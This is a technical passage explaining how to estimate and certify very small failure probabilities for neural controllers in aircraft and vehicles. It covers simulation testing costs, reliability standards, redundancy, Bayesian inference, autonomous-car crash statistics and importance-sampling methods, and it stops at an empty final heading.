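Test hours cost less in simulation. At one second each, the running example's 3 billion landings take 95 years on one core but 35 days on 1,000 cores, which a well-funded team could afford. Whether testing can certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ therefore depends on how long one run takes.

Many simulators are slower. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' 381 camera-guided taxi runs took two hours, or about 19 seconds each. A simulator that includes the real flight computer usually has to run in real time, so a two-minute landing takes two minutes to simulate. The last column gives the strictest target that 1,000 machines can certify in 30 days at δ = 0.05.

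| Type of run | Time per run | 3 million runs, one machine | 3 billion runs, 1,000 machines | Strictest target in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulated landing | 1 second | 35 days | 35 days | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Simulated taxiing with camera images | 19 seconds | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Landing simulated in real time | 2 minutes | 11 years | 11 years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Real flight | 1 hour | 342 years | 342 years | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

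If a run takes c seconds and the team has T machine-seconds, the lowest failure rate that plain testing can certify is about 3c/T. With a simulator 100 times slower, that rate is 100 times higher.

Retraining multiplies the computing time, because each new version must be tested again. Testing 100 versions takes 24 years on one core at a target failure rate of 10⁻⁶, and 24 years on 1,000 cores at 10⁻⁹.

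### Testing in real time

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing could establish the failure rates that aviation requires of software. In their example, a system must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take 114,000 years to appear on average. They thought testing more than ten copies would rarely be affordable, because fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive.

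One failure is also weak evidence. Their test continues until the third failure to distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and about a 1% chance of accepting the bad one. For the good system, that takes 3 × 10¹⁰ hours on average, or 342 years with 10,000 copies. This matches the 342 years for 1,000 aircraft only by coincidence, because their target is ten times stricter and they assume ten times as many copies. A tester could accept the system as soon as the total test time passed 8.2 billion hours without a third failure, which would shorten the test to 93 years.

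Accelerated testing would still take too long for flight-control software, which reads new inputs at least ten times a second. At ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the first failure takes over a million years on average. With the same failure requirement and test speed, software that receives one input a month would take 16 days, but testers cannot lower a flight controller's input rate. Tests may also run slower than this, because deciding whether each answer is correct often takes longer than computing it.

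A modern simulated landing avoids the last difficulty, because the simulation records where and how hard the aircraft touches down. If a two-minute landing takes one second to simulate, the test runs 120 times faster than real time. For a controller that is active throughout the flight, 3 billion hours of testing would then take about 2.9 years on 1,000 cores. Butler and Finelli's conclusion still applies to tests on real equipment, but it applies to simulation only to the extent that the simulator is slow. A fast simulator must also be accurate.

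They also examined a way to avoid the long final test, in which developers fix each fault as it appears, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate it to the target. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. The fitted curve reaches 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years of real-time testing.

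Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later repairs remove faults that cause fewer failures and take longer to find. In their data from a command and control system, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. A team that retrains a neural controller on its crashes can expect a similar slowdown.

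### Failure-free hours in a safety standard

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A table in Annex D of Part 7 gives the failure-free hours that previously developed software needs for each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table, and *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives a different set of counts.

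| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Annex D, 95% confidence | Annex D, 99% confidence | Ladkin, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 300 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 460 million | 30 million |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 46 million | 3 million |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 300,000 |

The counts are 3.0/ε for 95% confidence and 4.6/ε for 99%. Daniels and Tudor print 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99%, fewer than for 95%, which is presumably a misprint. Annex D takes ε from the strict end of each band. Ladkin takes it from the lenient end, which is enough to place a system within the band. The annex is informative, so following it is optional.

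For functions that act only on demand, the standard sets the SIL 4 range at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. For 95% confidence, Annex D gives 300,000 demands without a failure. At one second per demand, that takes three and a half days on one core.

Ladkin considers the annex unhelpful because it tells non-experts too little about when the arithmetic applies. It applies only if past inputs have the same distribution as future ones and the records contain every failure. In one assessment, a developer was sure that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but the software stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

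Daniels and Tudor object more fundamentally that software with internal memory does not behave like a coin with a fixed bias. A program with a faulty 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. The objection does not undermine tests of whole episodes if the controller returns to the same initial state before each one, as Ladkin also accepts. But if the controller runs for weeks in service without a reset, testers must choose its starting memory, which raises the same problem as choosing the starting state of a one-minute flight window.

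They also argue that service experience supports the existing approach. In nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed any loss of a passenger aircraft in service to software that was developed under the aviation standard DO-178B and failed to implement its requirements. The requirements were sometimes at fault, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where the software did what its specification required after a sensor failed. One of the two writers runs a firm that sells a formal verification tool. The record also covers many different programs, so it is better evidence about the development process than about any one program. An episode test would count a 737 MAX crash as a failure even if the software met its specification, provided that the nominal distribution included failed sensors.

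### Redundant controllers and independence

A designer may hope to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per landing by combining two less reliable parts. Suppose a neural controller fails on 1 landing in 100,000 and a backup on 1 in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same landing with probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. Two zero-failure tests, each with an allowed error of 2.5%, could establish these rates with about 406,000 runs instead of 3 billion.

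Butler and Finelli analyse the same idea for three programs that vote. If each program gives a wrong answer once in a million executions, independently of the others, the probability that two or more are wrong together is 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, Butler and Finelli put the probability of failure in an hour anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100.

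The same conditions can be hard for both systems. Write a(**x**) and b(**x**) for the chances that the neural controller and the backup fail under conditions **x**. Even if nothing else links them, the probability that both fail is the average of a(**x**)b(**x**), which equals

p_A × p_B + Cov(a, b),

where p_A and p_B are the two overall failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if both systems tend to struggle in the same conditions. Suppose all failures of both occur in severe wind shear, which affects 1 landing in 1,000. In wind shear, the neural controller then fails 1 time in 100 and the backup 1 time in 10. Both fail on 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ of all landings, a thousand times more often than the product of the overall rates suggests.

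Littlewood and Strigini list this varying difficulty and similar mistakes by different programmers among the reasons why separately written programs fail together. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed on 0.07% of them on average. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data, in which a majority vote among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine on average. If the versions had failed independently at that average rate, the vote would have reduced failures roughly 500-fold.

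An experiment can therefore refute independence, but Butler and Finelli show that it cannot confirm it at the required level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁷. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. The engineers might conclude that the versions are independent, although 100 years without a joint failure only puts an upper bound of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour on the joint rate. For the whole system to meet 10⁻⁹ per hour, the joint rate must be at least that low, and measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the whole system.

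The same calculation applies to the landing system. The tester has to test the backup on landings where the neural controller has failed. Showing that the backup fails on at most 1 in 10,000 of these takes 30,000 of them, and finding each one takes 100,000 simulated landings on average, for a total of 3 billion. If the controller fails with probability p and the backup may fail in a share q of those cases, the count is (3/q) × (1/p) = 3/(pq), which depends only on the product pq. Redundancy can still make the aircraft safer, but it reduces the number of test runs only if the tester can produce the controller's failures in fewer runs than by waiting for them, and in the proportions in which they would naturally occur.

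### Adding evidence from before the test

Test results are rarely the only evidence. The developers may have built similar controllers before or proved some properties of the network. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor uses this evidence to form a prior, a probability distribution that describes their belief about the failure rate. They then update the prior with the test results. This gives the probability that the controller is good, which a confidence error δ does not provide.

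Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

With a = 1 and b = 0, which represents near-complete ignorance, the probability that a system runs another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours, so a median remaining time to failure of 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing.

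A stronger prior belief shortens the test by little more than the hours it adds to the median time to failure. With a = 1, that median is b hours at the start of the test and b + t₀ hours after t₀ hours without failure, so each failure-free hour adds one hour. An assessor who wants a median of a million hours after a thousand failure-free hours must therefore start with a median of 999,000 hours.

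A developer's record is also limited evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have since worked on conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only part of a prior. For example, the assessor states a confidence θ that p is at most some value p₀, which is below the target ε. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. That prior puts probability θ exactly at p₀ and the rest just above ε, where a bad controller is most likely to pass. After N runs without a failure, the odds that the controller meets the target are at least

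(θ/(1 − θ)) × e^(N(ε − p₀)).

Suppose ε = 10⁻⁹ and p₀ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure that the controller meets the target, which requires odds of 19 to 1. With θ = 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1, and reaching 19 to 1 takes 830 million clean runs. With θ = 94%, it takes about 210 million, and with θ = 50% it takes 3.3 billion, more than the zero-failure test requires. Ten million clean runs, which take a few months on one core, would raise the assessor's confidence only from 94.96% to 95%.

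The assessor must also have grounds for believing that the failure rate is below the target. If p₀ equals ε, the exponent is zero and clean runs do not change the odds. In the example, 90% confidence that p is at most 10⁻¹⁰ could come from eight earlier controllers that met that figure, but showing this for even one of them would have taken 30 billion runs. Evidence that does not come from test runs, such as a proof about the network, avoids this problem, although someone still has to estimate the probability that the proof contains an error or that its model does not match the aircraft.

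### Road vehicles

Driving is easier to test than flying because people crash cars more often. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times the aviation limit. Showing a rate no higher than this at 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at that speed would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

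Estimating a rate of this size to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same 100 cars 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. A December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts the calculation but questions the fleet size. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years and the 275 million miles just over five months.

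The number of miles needed to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers depends on how much safer they are. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes to RAND a figure of 5 billion miles for showing a 20% improvement. The normal approximation gives the same figure if a fleet that really is 20% safer should have a 50% chance of passing. For a fleet that is 80% safer, it gives only 78 million miles, but no fleet can pass an exact test with fewer than 275 million. The 2020 paper criticises the RAND figure and two similar ones from industry for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

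Plain counting is now feasible for crashes that cause serious injury or death, because a real fleet has driven a comparable distance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's own analysis puts its rate of such crashes at 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. These figures imply about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the exact 95% upper bound is 7.75/271.3, or 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate.

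Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo combines them with serious-injury crashes. RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies in those miles. RAND's human fatality rate also covers every type of road and vehicle, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

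Waymo's total also combines miles from successive software releases, each approved separately, so it does not measure a single fixed controller. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the total grew by 50 million miles between the last two reports, which were three months apart. At that pace, a single release would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and any update in that time would restart the count. Waymo bases its claim that its cars are safe enough on a separate review before each release, not on the crash statistics.

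The human rate is uncertain too, because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but does not adjust the rate of serious injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, made its own comparison using about 50 million Waymo miles. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 4% higher than the human rate. The comparison was possible only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other operators don't have to publish theirs, and outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without it.

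## How does importance sampling estimate a rare failure with fewer runs?

Nearly all the runs in a plain test use conditions that the controller handles well. Importance sampling draws the dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then corrects the count for this. This gives an estimate of p, and turning it into a certificate takes further steps.

### Draw, weight and average

The landing controller, again, fails only in severe wind shear. Wind shear affects 1 landing in 1,000, and the controller then fails 1 time in 100, so its failure probability p is 10⁻⁵. In 10,000 ordinary simulated landings, the tester would most likely see no failure. If the tester instead puts wind shear into half of them, about 50 landings fail. Wind shear comes up 500 times more often in this test than in use, so each failure counts for 1/500 = 0.002. Fifty failures add up to 0.1, and dividing by 10,000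 runs gives 10⁻⁵, the correct value.

The altered distribution is called the proposal distribution. As before, **x** stands for everything left to chance in an episode. Write n(**x**) for its probability density under the nominal distribution, q(**x**) for its density under the proposal, and F(**x**) for the result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The tester then does three things:

1. Draw N episodes from the proposal and simulate each one.
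2. Give each episode the importance weight w(**x**) = n(**x**)/q(**x**).
3. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by N.

This gives the estimate

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(**x**ᵢ) F(**x**ᵢ).

It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test is exactly p. Each run contributes w(**x**)F(**x**), and the average contribution under the proposal is

∫ q(**x**) × (n(**x**)/q(**x**)) × F(**x**) d**x** = ∫ n(**x**) F(**x**) d**x** = p.

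The densities q cancel, so this works for any proposal whose density q is greater than zero wherever a failure is possible in ordinary use. If a tester simulated only wind shear, the estimate would leave out every failure in calm air.

The estimate can be inaccurate even when the condition is met. In the example, half of the landings have no wind shear, and each has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. A single failure among them would add 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, twenty times as much as the 50 wind-shear failures combined.

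### How many runs the estimate needs

The usual measure of accuracy is the relative error, the standard error divided by p. For plain sampling it is √((1 − p)/(pN)), or roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁹ this means 10¹¹ runs, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. That is 33 times as many runs as a zero-failure test needs at the same target.

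For importance sampling, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × (∫ n(**x**)² F(**x**)/q(**x**) d**x** − p²).

The integral is the second moment of a single run's contribution, meaning the average of its square. It equals p × w̄, where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that would occur in ordinary use. With M = w̄/p, the number of runs for a relative error r is

N = (M − 1)/r².

In plain sampling every weight is 1, so M = 1/p. In the wind-shear example w̄ is 0.002, so M = 200, and a 10% error takes about 20,000 runs instead of 10 million. Making failures 500 times more frequent cuts the number of runs by the same factor if all failures have the same weight.

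The best possible value is M = 1, which gives a variance of zero. The proposal that achieves it is

q\*(**x**) = n(**x**) F(**x**)/p.

The ideal proposal density draws only failures, in the proportions in which they occur naturally. Every failure then has weight p, so a single run would give p exactly. Nobody can write down this density without already knowing p and which conditions make the controller fail, but testers can try to approximate it. M measures how far a real proposal falls short of this ideal.

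### A disturbance beyond six standard deviations

An example with one random number shows how large the saving can be. Suppose the disturbance x follows a standard normal distribution and the controller fails whenever x exceeds 6. Then the failure probability p is about 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and plain sampling needs about 10¹¹ runs to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

If x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and the same standard deviation, half of the runs fail. The weight is e^(18 − 6x), which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6 and falls quickly as x increases. The integral in the variance formula is e³⁶ × Q(12), where Q(12) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻³³ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 12. Dividing by p² gives M ≈ 7.9, so a 10% relative error takes about 690 runs.

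The mean of the proposal has to be roughly right, as the same calculation shows for other values.

| Mean of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 1 in a billion | 100 billion |
| 3 | 0.13% | 94,000 |
| 5 | 16% | 1,300 |
| 6 | 50% | 690 |
| 7 | 84% | 1,100 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 57,000 |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 35 billion |

A high failure rate in the test therefore doesn't show that the proposal is good. About 96% of the failure probability lies between 6 and 6.5, and a proposal centred on 12 draws a value from that range about twice in 100 million runs. In a test of 1,000 runs, essentially all would fail, but the estimate would be many orders of magnitude too low.

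A missed failure region is harder to notice. Suppose the controller also fails when x is below −6, which doubles p. With the proposal centred on 6, the estimate is still unbiased in theory, because a value below −6 would have a weight of at least 3 × 10²³. But such a value occurs about twice in 10³³ runs, so in practice the tester gets half the true p, with an apparent relative error of 10%. If the tester knows that the second region exists, drawing half of the runs from a second normal distribution centred on −6 solves the problem, and about 690 runs in total are again enough.

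This agrees with the earlier result that choosing scenarios saves few runs unless the tester knows something about where the controller fails. Importance sampling is one way to use that knowledge.

### Why long episodes are harder

A landing contains hundreds of random disturbances, not one. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, draw the disturbance at each time step from a proposal that may depend on the current state s of the vehicle. The weight of an episode with T steps is then a product,

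w = Π n(xₜ | sₜ)/q(xₜ | sₜ), over t = 1, …, T.

The probabilities that describe the vehicle and the controller appear in both densities and cancel. The tester therefore needs a formula only for the disturbances, not for the network or the simulator, so the method works the same way for a neural controller as for any other.

Small errors in the proposal accumulate because, if the steps are independent, M for the whole episode is the product of the values for the single steps. Suppose the disturbances are normal and the mean of the proposal is wrong by 0.22 standard deviations at every step. Each step then contributes a factor of 1.05, and over 200 steps M grows to 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000.

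| Steps | Runs for a 10% relative error, M = 1.05 per step | M = 1.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 165 | 22 |
| 40 | 600 | 49 |
| 100 | 13,000 | 170 |
| 200 | 1.7 million | 630 |

The 200-step system that Delecki and colleagues tested has a failure probability of p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, for which plain sampling would need about 1.5 million runs. An error of 0.22 standard deviations per step would therefore cancel the entire reduction in runs, while an error of 0.1 standard deviations (M = 1.01) would preserve most of it.

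One way to limit the growth is to alter only a few quantities, such as the starting position and the average wind, and draw all other disturbances from the nominal distribution, so they don't change the weight. According to Corso and colleagues, earlier importance sampling of sequential systems, including *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, mostly controlled a small set of fixed parameters like these. This approach is less efficient when failures depend on the timing of many small gusts.

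### Moving towards failure in stages

The proposals in the normal example came from knowing the answer. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed, finds one from the runs themselves. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. Each round has four steps:

1. Simulate a batch of episodes drawn from the current proposal and compute their weights.
2. Sort the episodes by score.
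3. Set a temporary failure threshold that a fixed share of the batch, say 10%, exceeds. If this threshold is stricter than the real one, use the real one.
4. Fit a new proposal to the episodes beyond the threshold, counting each by its weight.

In the normal example, let the score be x itself, keep the width at 1 and ignore sampling noise. The first batch comes from the nominal distribution, and its top 10% lies above 1.28, with an average of 1.76, which becomes the centre of the proposal for the second round. The next three rounds move the centre to 3.3, 4.8 and 6.2, by which point the threshold has reached 6. With 1,000 runs per round, the search takes 4,000 runs and the final estimate another 700 or so.

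The weights in step 4 keep the fit close to the failures most likely in ordinary use. The method is named after the quantity that the fit minimises, which measures how poorly the new proposal matches the ideal q\*.

If the tester also lets the method fit the width, the last proposal has a standard deviation of only 0.155. Beyond 6, its density falls so much faster than the nominal density that the variance of the estimate is infinite. A common protection is a defensive mixture, which draws, for example, 10% of the runs from the nominal distribution, so that no weight can exceed 10. Dietrich and colleagues use such a mixture because they want a guarantee as well as an estimate. The mixture helps little when the proposal misses a failure region, though. With 10% of the runs from the nominal distribution and the rest from the proposal centred on 6, the two-sided example takes about 250 billion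 runs, five times as many as plain sampling.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also reports that cross-entropy estimates become less stable with several separate failure regions. A single normal distribution must either cover one region or spread thinly over all of them.

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used adaptive importance sampling to estimate how often a complete self-driving system would crash on a simulated highway in ordinary traffic. The system used deep learning for perception and control, so the study tested a neural controller in closed loop.

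### Proposals that react to the vehicle's state

An inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright, can fall to the left or to the right. A proposal that always pushes left finds only half of the failures, but one that pushes in the direction the rod is leaning can find both kinds.

Corso and colleagues derive the ideal version of such a proposal. Let V(s) be the probability of failure when the system is in state s. At each step, the proposal multiplies the nominal density of every disturbance by V(next state)/V(current state). A gust that doubles the chance of a crash becomes twice as likely. If each disturbance fully determines the next state, the weight of a failed episode is

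(V(s₀)/V(s₁)) × (V(s₁)/V(s₂)) × … × (V(s_{T−1})/V(s_T)) = V(s₀)/V(s_T) = p,

because V is 1 once the system has failed and V at the fixed starting state s₀ is p. This is the zero-variance proposal again, broken into steps. It requires V for every state, which is even more than p.

They approximate it with two algorithms from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The value-based algorithm trains a network to predict the chance of failure after each disturbance and derives the proposal from that network. The policy-gradient algorithm trains the proposal network directly. It simulates a batch of episodes, sets a temporary threshold as in the cross-entropy method, and makes the disturbances in the episodes beyond that threshold more likely, in proportion to the weights. Either algorithm can also train several proposals at once. The algorithm assigns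 each failed episode to the proposal most likely to produce it, so the proposals can specialise in different kinds of failure.

The test system was a pendulum with a rule-based controller and random torques over 20 steps. In the version with continuous torques, 5 million plain runs gave a reference failure probability p of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. Each method then had 50,000 runs, including training runs, and was repeated ten times. The average absolute error was 103% for plain sampling, 52% for a cross-entropy method with one proposal, and 51% for the policy-gradient method with one proposal. With two proposals, the policy-gradient error fell to 10%. The reference value comes from only about 98 failures, so its own relative error is about 10%, and the experiment cannot show how far below 10% the method's error is.

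Corso and colleagues also tried a defensive mixture, which did not help. They suggest that the nominal part of the mixture never produced a failure. Both algorithms did not work in early trials with many disturbance variables per step.

Delecki and colleagues attribute such difficulties to the noise in the weights, which also affects training. Their own algorithm keeps a set of episodes that drift towards failure, and trains the proposal on that set:

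1. Simulate a new batch with the current proposal network and store the results with their weights.
2. Pair each new episode with one in the set. The new episode replaces the old one with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the weights of the new and old episodes, multiplied by a smooth score that rises from 0 to 1 around the failure threshold.
3. Train the network to make the disturbances in the set more likely.
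4. After the last round, compute the estimate from all stored results.

Step 2 does not require p because it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose density is known only up to a constant. Using the early batches in step 4 does not bias the estimate, because each batch comes from a proposal that was fixed before its runs began.

The experiments covered four systems, again with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repetitions. The reference values came from ten million plain runs. The table gives the average error relative to the reference and the spread between repetitions.

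| System | Steps | Reference p | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −41% ± 28% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −26% ± 55% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −91% ± 10% | −5% ± 27% |
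| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | −91% ± 45% | +6% ± 10% |

The cross-entropy result for the pendulum is the most misleading in the table. Its proposal pushed the rod in only one direction, so it missed half of the failures, yet the ten repetitions agreed to within about 5%. Repeating a test with the same method can therefore give a stable estimate that is wrong.

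If the spread is the standard deviation between repetitions, plain sampling would need about 14 million runs to match the new method on the pendulum (about 280 times as many as the new method used), 1.5 million on the F-16 (30 times), 1.0 million on the crosswalk (20 times) and 0.6 million on collision avoidance (12 times). These savings are useful but much smaller than the factor of 150 million in the normal example. One reason is that these failures are much less rare, so there is less to save. The experiments do not show how the savings would change at p = 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling could not provide a reference value.

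The learned proposal can also show how a failure happens. The F-16 begins in a dive, and its controller levels the wings before pulling up. The proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed it. All runs started at the same altitude and attitude, so the reference p applies only to that dive.

### Surrogates for slow simulators

If each run takes minutes or hours, even 50,000 are too many. A surrogate is a simple statistical model, fitted to a small number of runs, that predicts the results of others. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for every untested condition and how uncertain that value is. Each round adds three runs. The first tests a condition that has high uncertainty and is likely to occur in use,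 the second tests one on the predicted edge of a failure region, and the third tests one chosen at random within the predicted failure regions. The surrogate is then refitted to all the results.

Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated images at different approach angles and distances to the runway, and an image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. Of 999 images, 571 were failures. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, so plain sampling would have produced about 6. The true probability was unknown, but on three artificial test functions with two variables, the same procedure came within 1% of the known answer after 999 evaluations.

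For systems that always give the same output for the same input, Moss and colleagues compute this estimate from the surrogate rather than from weighted failures of the real system. They lay a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two variables, use the surrogate to predict which points fail, and add up the nominal probabilities of those points. The estimate is therefore only as good as the surrogate, and the unbiasedness proof does not apply. In a trial on a function with two separate failure regions, the error was 94% when all 90 runs were placed near the predicted edges and 4% when they were divided among the three aims.

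The grid also limits the method to a few variables, since four at the same resolution would need 62.5 billion points. For more variables, Moss and colleagues refer to adaptive importance sampling. The figure 5.8 × 10⁻³ is a probability per image, so it does not give the failure probability of a whole landing, when the camera takes many images.

A surrogate can instead help to choose the proposal, while the simulator still determines whether each run fails. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes using a surrogate to approximate the failure region and fitting a density to that region to serve as the proposal. A poor surrogate increases M, which makes the estimate less accurate, but the weighted estimate stays unbiased as long as the proposal covers every failure.

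### Generative models as proposals

A proposal must be flexible enough to match oddly shaped failure regions, and the tester must be able to compute its density because the weight contains q(**x**). Normalizing flows meet both requirements. A flow is a neural network that turns random numbers from a simple distribution into samples through reversible steps, which makes the density of every sample computable.

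*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) passes several normal distributions through one shared flow, with a penalty that keeps them from settling on the same region. Training begins with an enlarged failure region that shrinks to the real one over hundreds of rounds. In the early rounds, 30% to 50% of the runs come from a broad distribution, which helps find new regions. After training, a fresh batch of 2,000 weighted runs gives the estimate.

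With two correlated random inputs and p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, 700 rounds of 100 runs followed by the final batch gave estimates with a relative spread of 7.6%. Plain sampling would need about 690 million runs for the same accuracy, nearly 10,000 times as many. With 40 inputs and p = 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, the spread was 12.3%, and plain sampling would need about 200 times as many runs to match it. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of proposals without a flow, and reports accurate estimates for p between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵.

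When there are several failure regions, using too few normal distributions can cause a large error. On a function with four failure regions, Helal and Elvira's method had an error of 49% with two normal distributions and 2% with four. With two, ten times as many runs per round lowered the error only to 38%. They note that choosing how many to use is easy if the number of failure regions is known, but for a trained controller that number is usually unknown. They tested the method on formulas rather than controlled systems.

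Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, used simulated vehicles. They train a flow on the outcomes of ordinary simulations, then search for failures among the simple random numbers it takes as input. The flow generates new outcomes, which count as failures if they fall inside an ellipsoid drawn around known failures. The next table compares the error of their cross-entropy version with the error of simply counting failures in the flow's training runs.

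| System | Reference p | Training runs | Relative error of a plain count | Error of the flow estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.0072 | 100,000 | 3.7% | +48.0% |
| Racing car in a corner | 0.0062 | 500,000 | 1.8% | −4.0% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.0043 | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | −61.5% |

In each case, the tester could have got a better estimate by counting failures. The flow can still be useful if the tester wants to examine many definitions of failure without simulating again, which Kruse and colleagues claim as one of its advantages. Another sampling algorithm gave almost the same errors of +47.9% for the robot and −61.4% for the F-16, which suggests that the errors come from the flow or the ellipsoids rather than from too few samples. Without the flow, the estimates for the F-16 missed almost all failures.

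Diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, can also produce failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains one to generate whole sequences of disturbances that make a system fail. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures how closely generated failures match real ones from plain simulation. The diffusion model scored 0.89 and the cross-entropy method 0.64, though the diffusion model missed a few rare failures in which the vehicles moved sideways in an unusual way. Realistic failures help engineers repair the system, but estimating the failure probability also requires the density of each sample, which is harder to compute for a diffusion model than for a flow.

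### Neural controllers and hidden pockets

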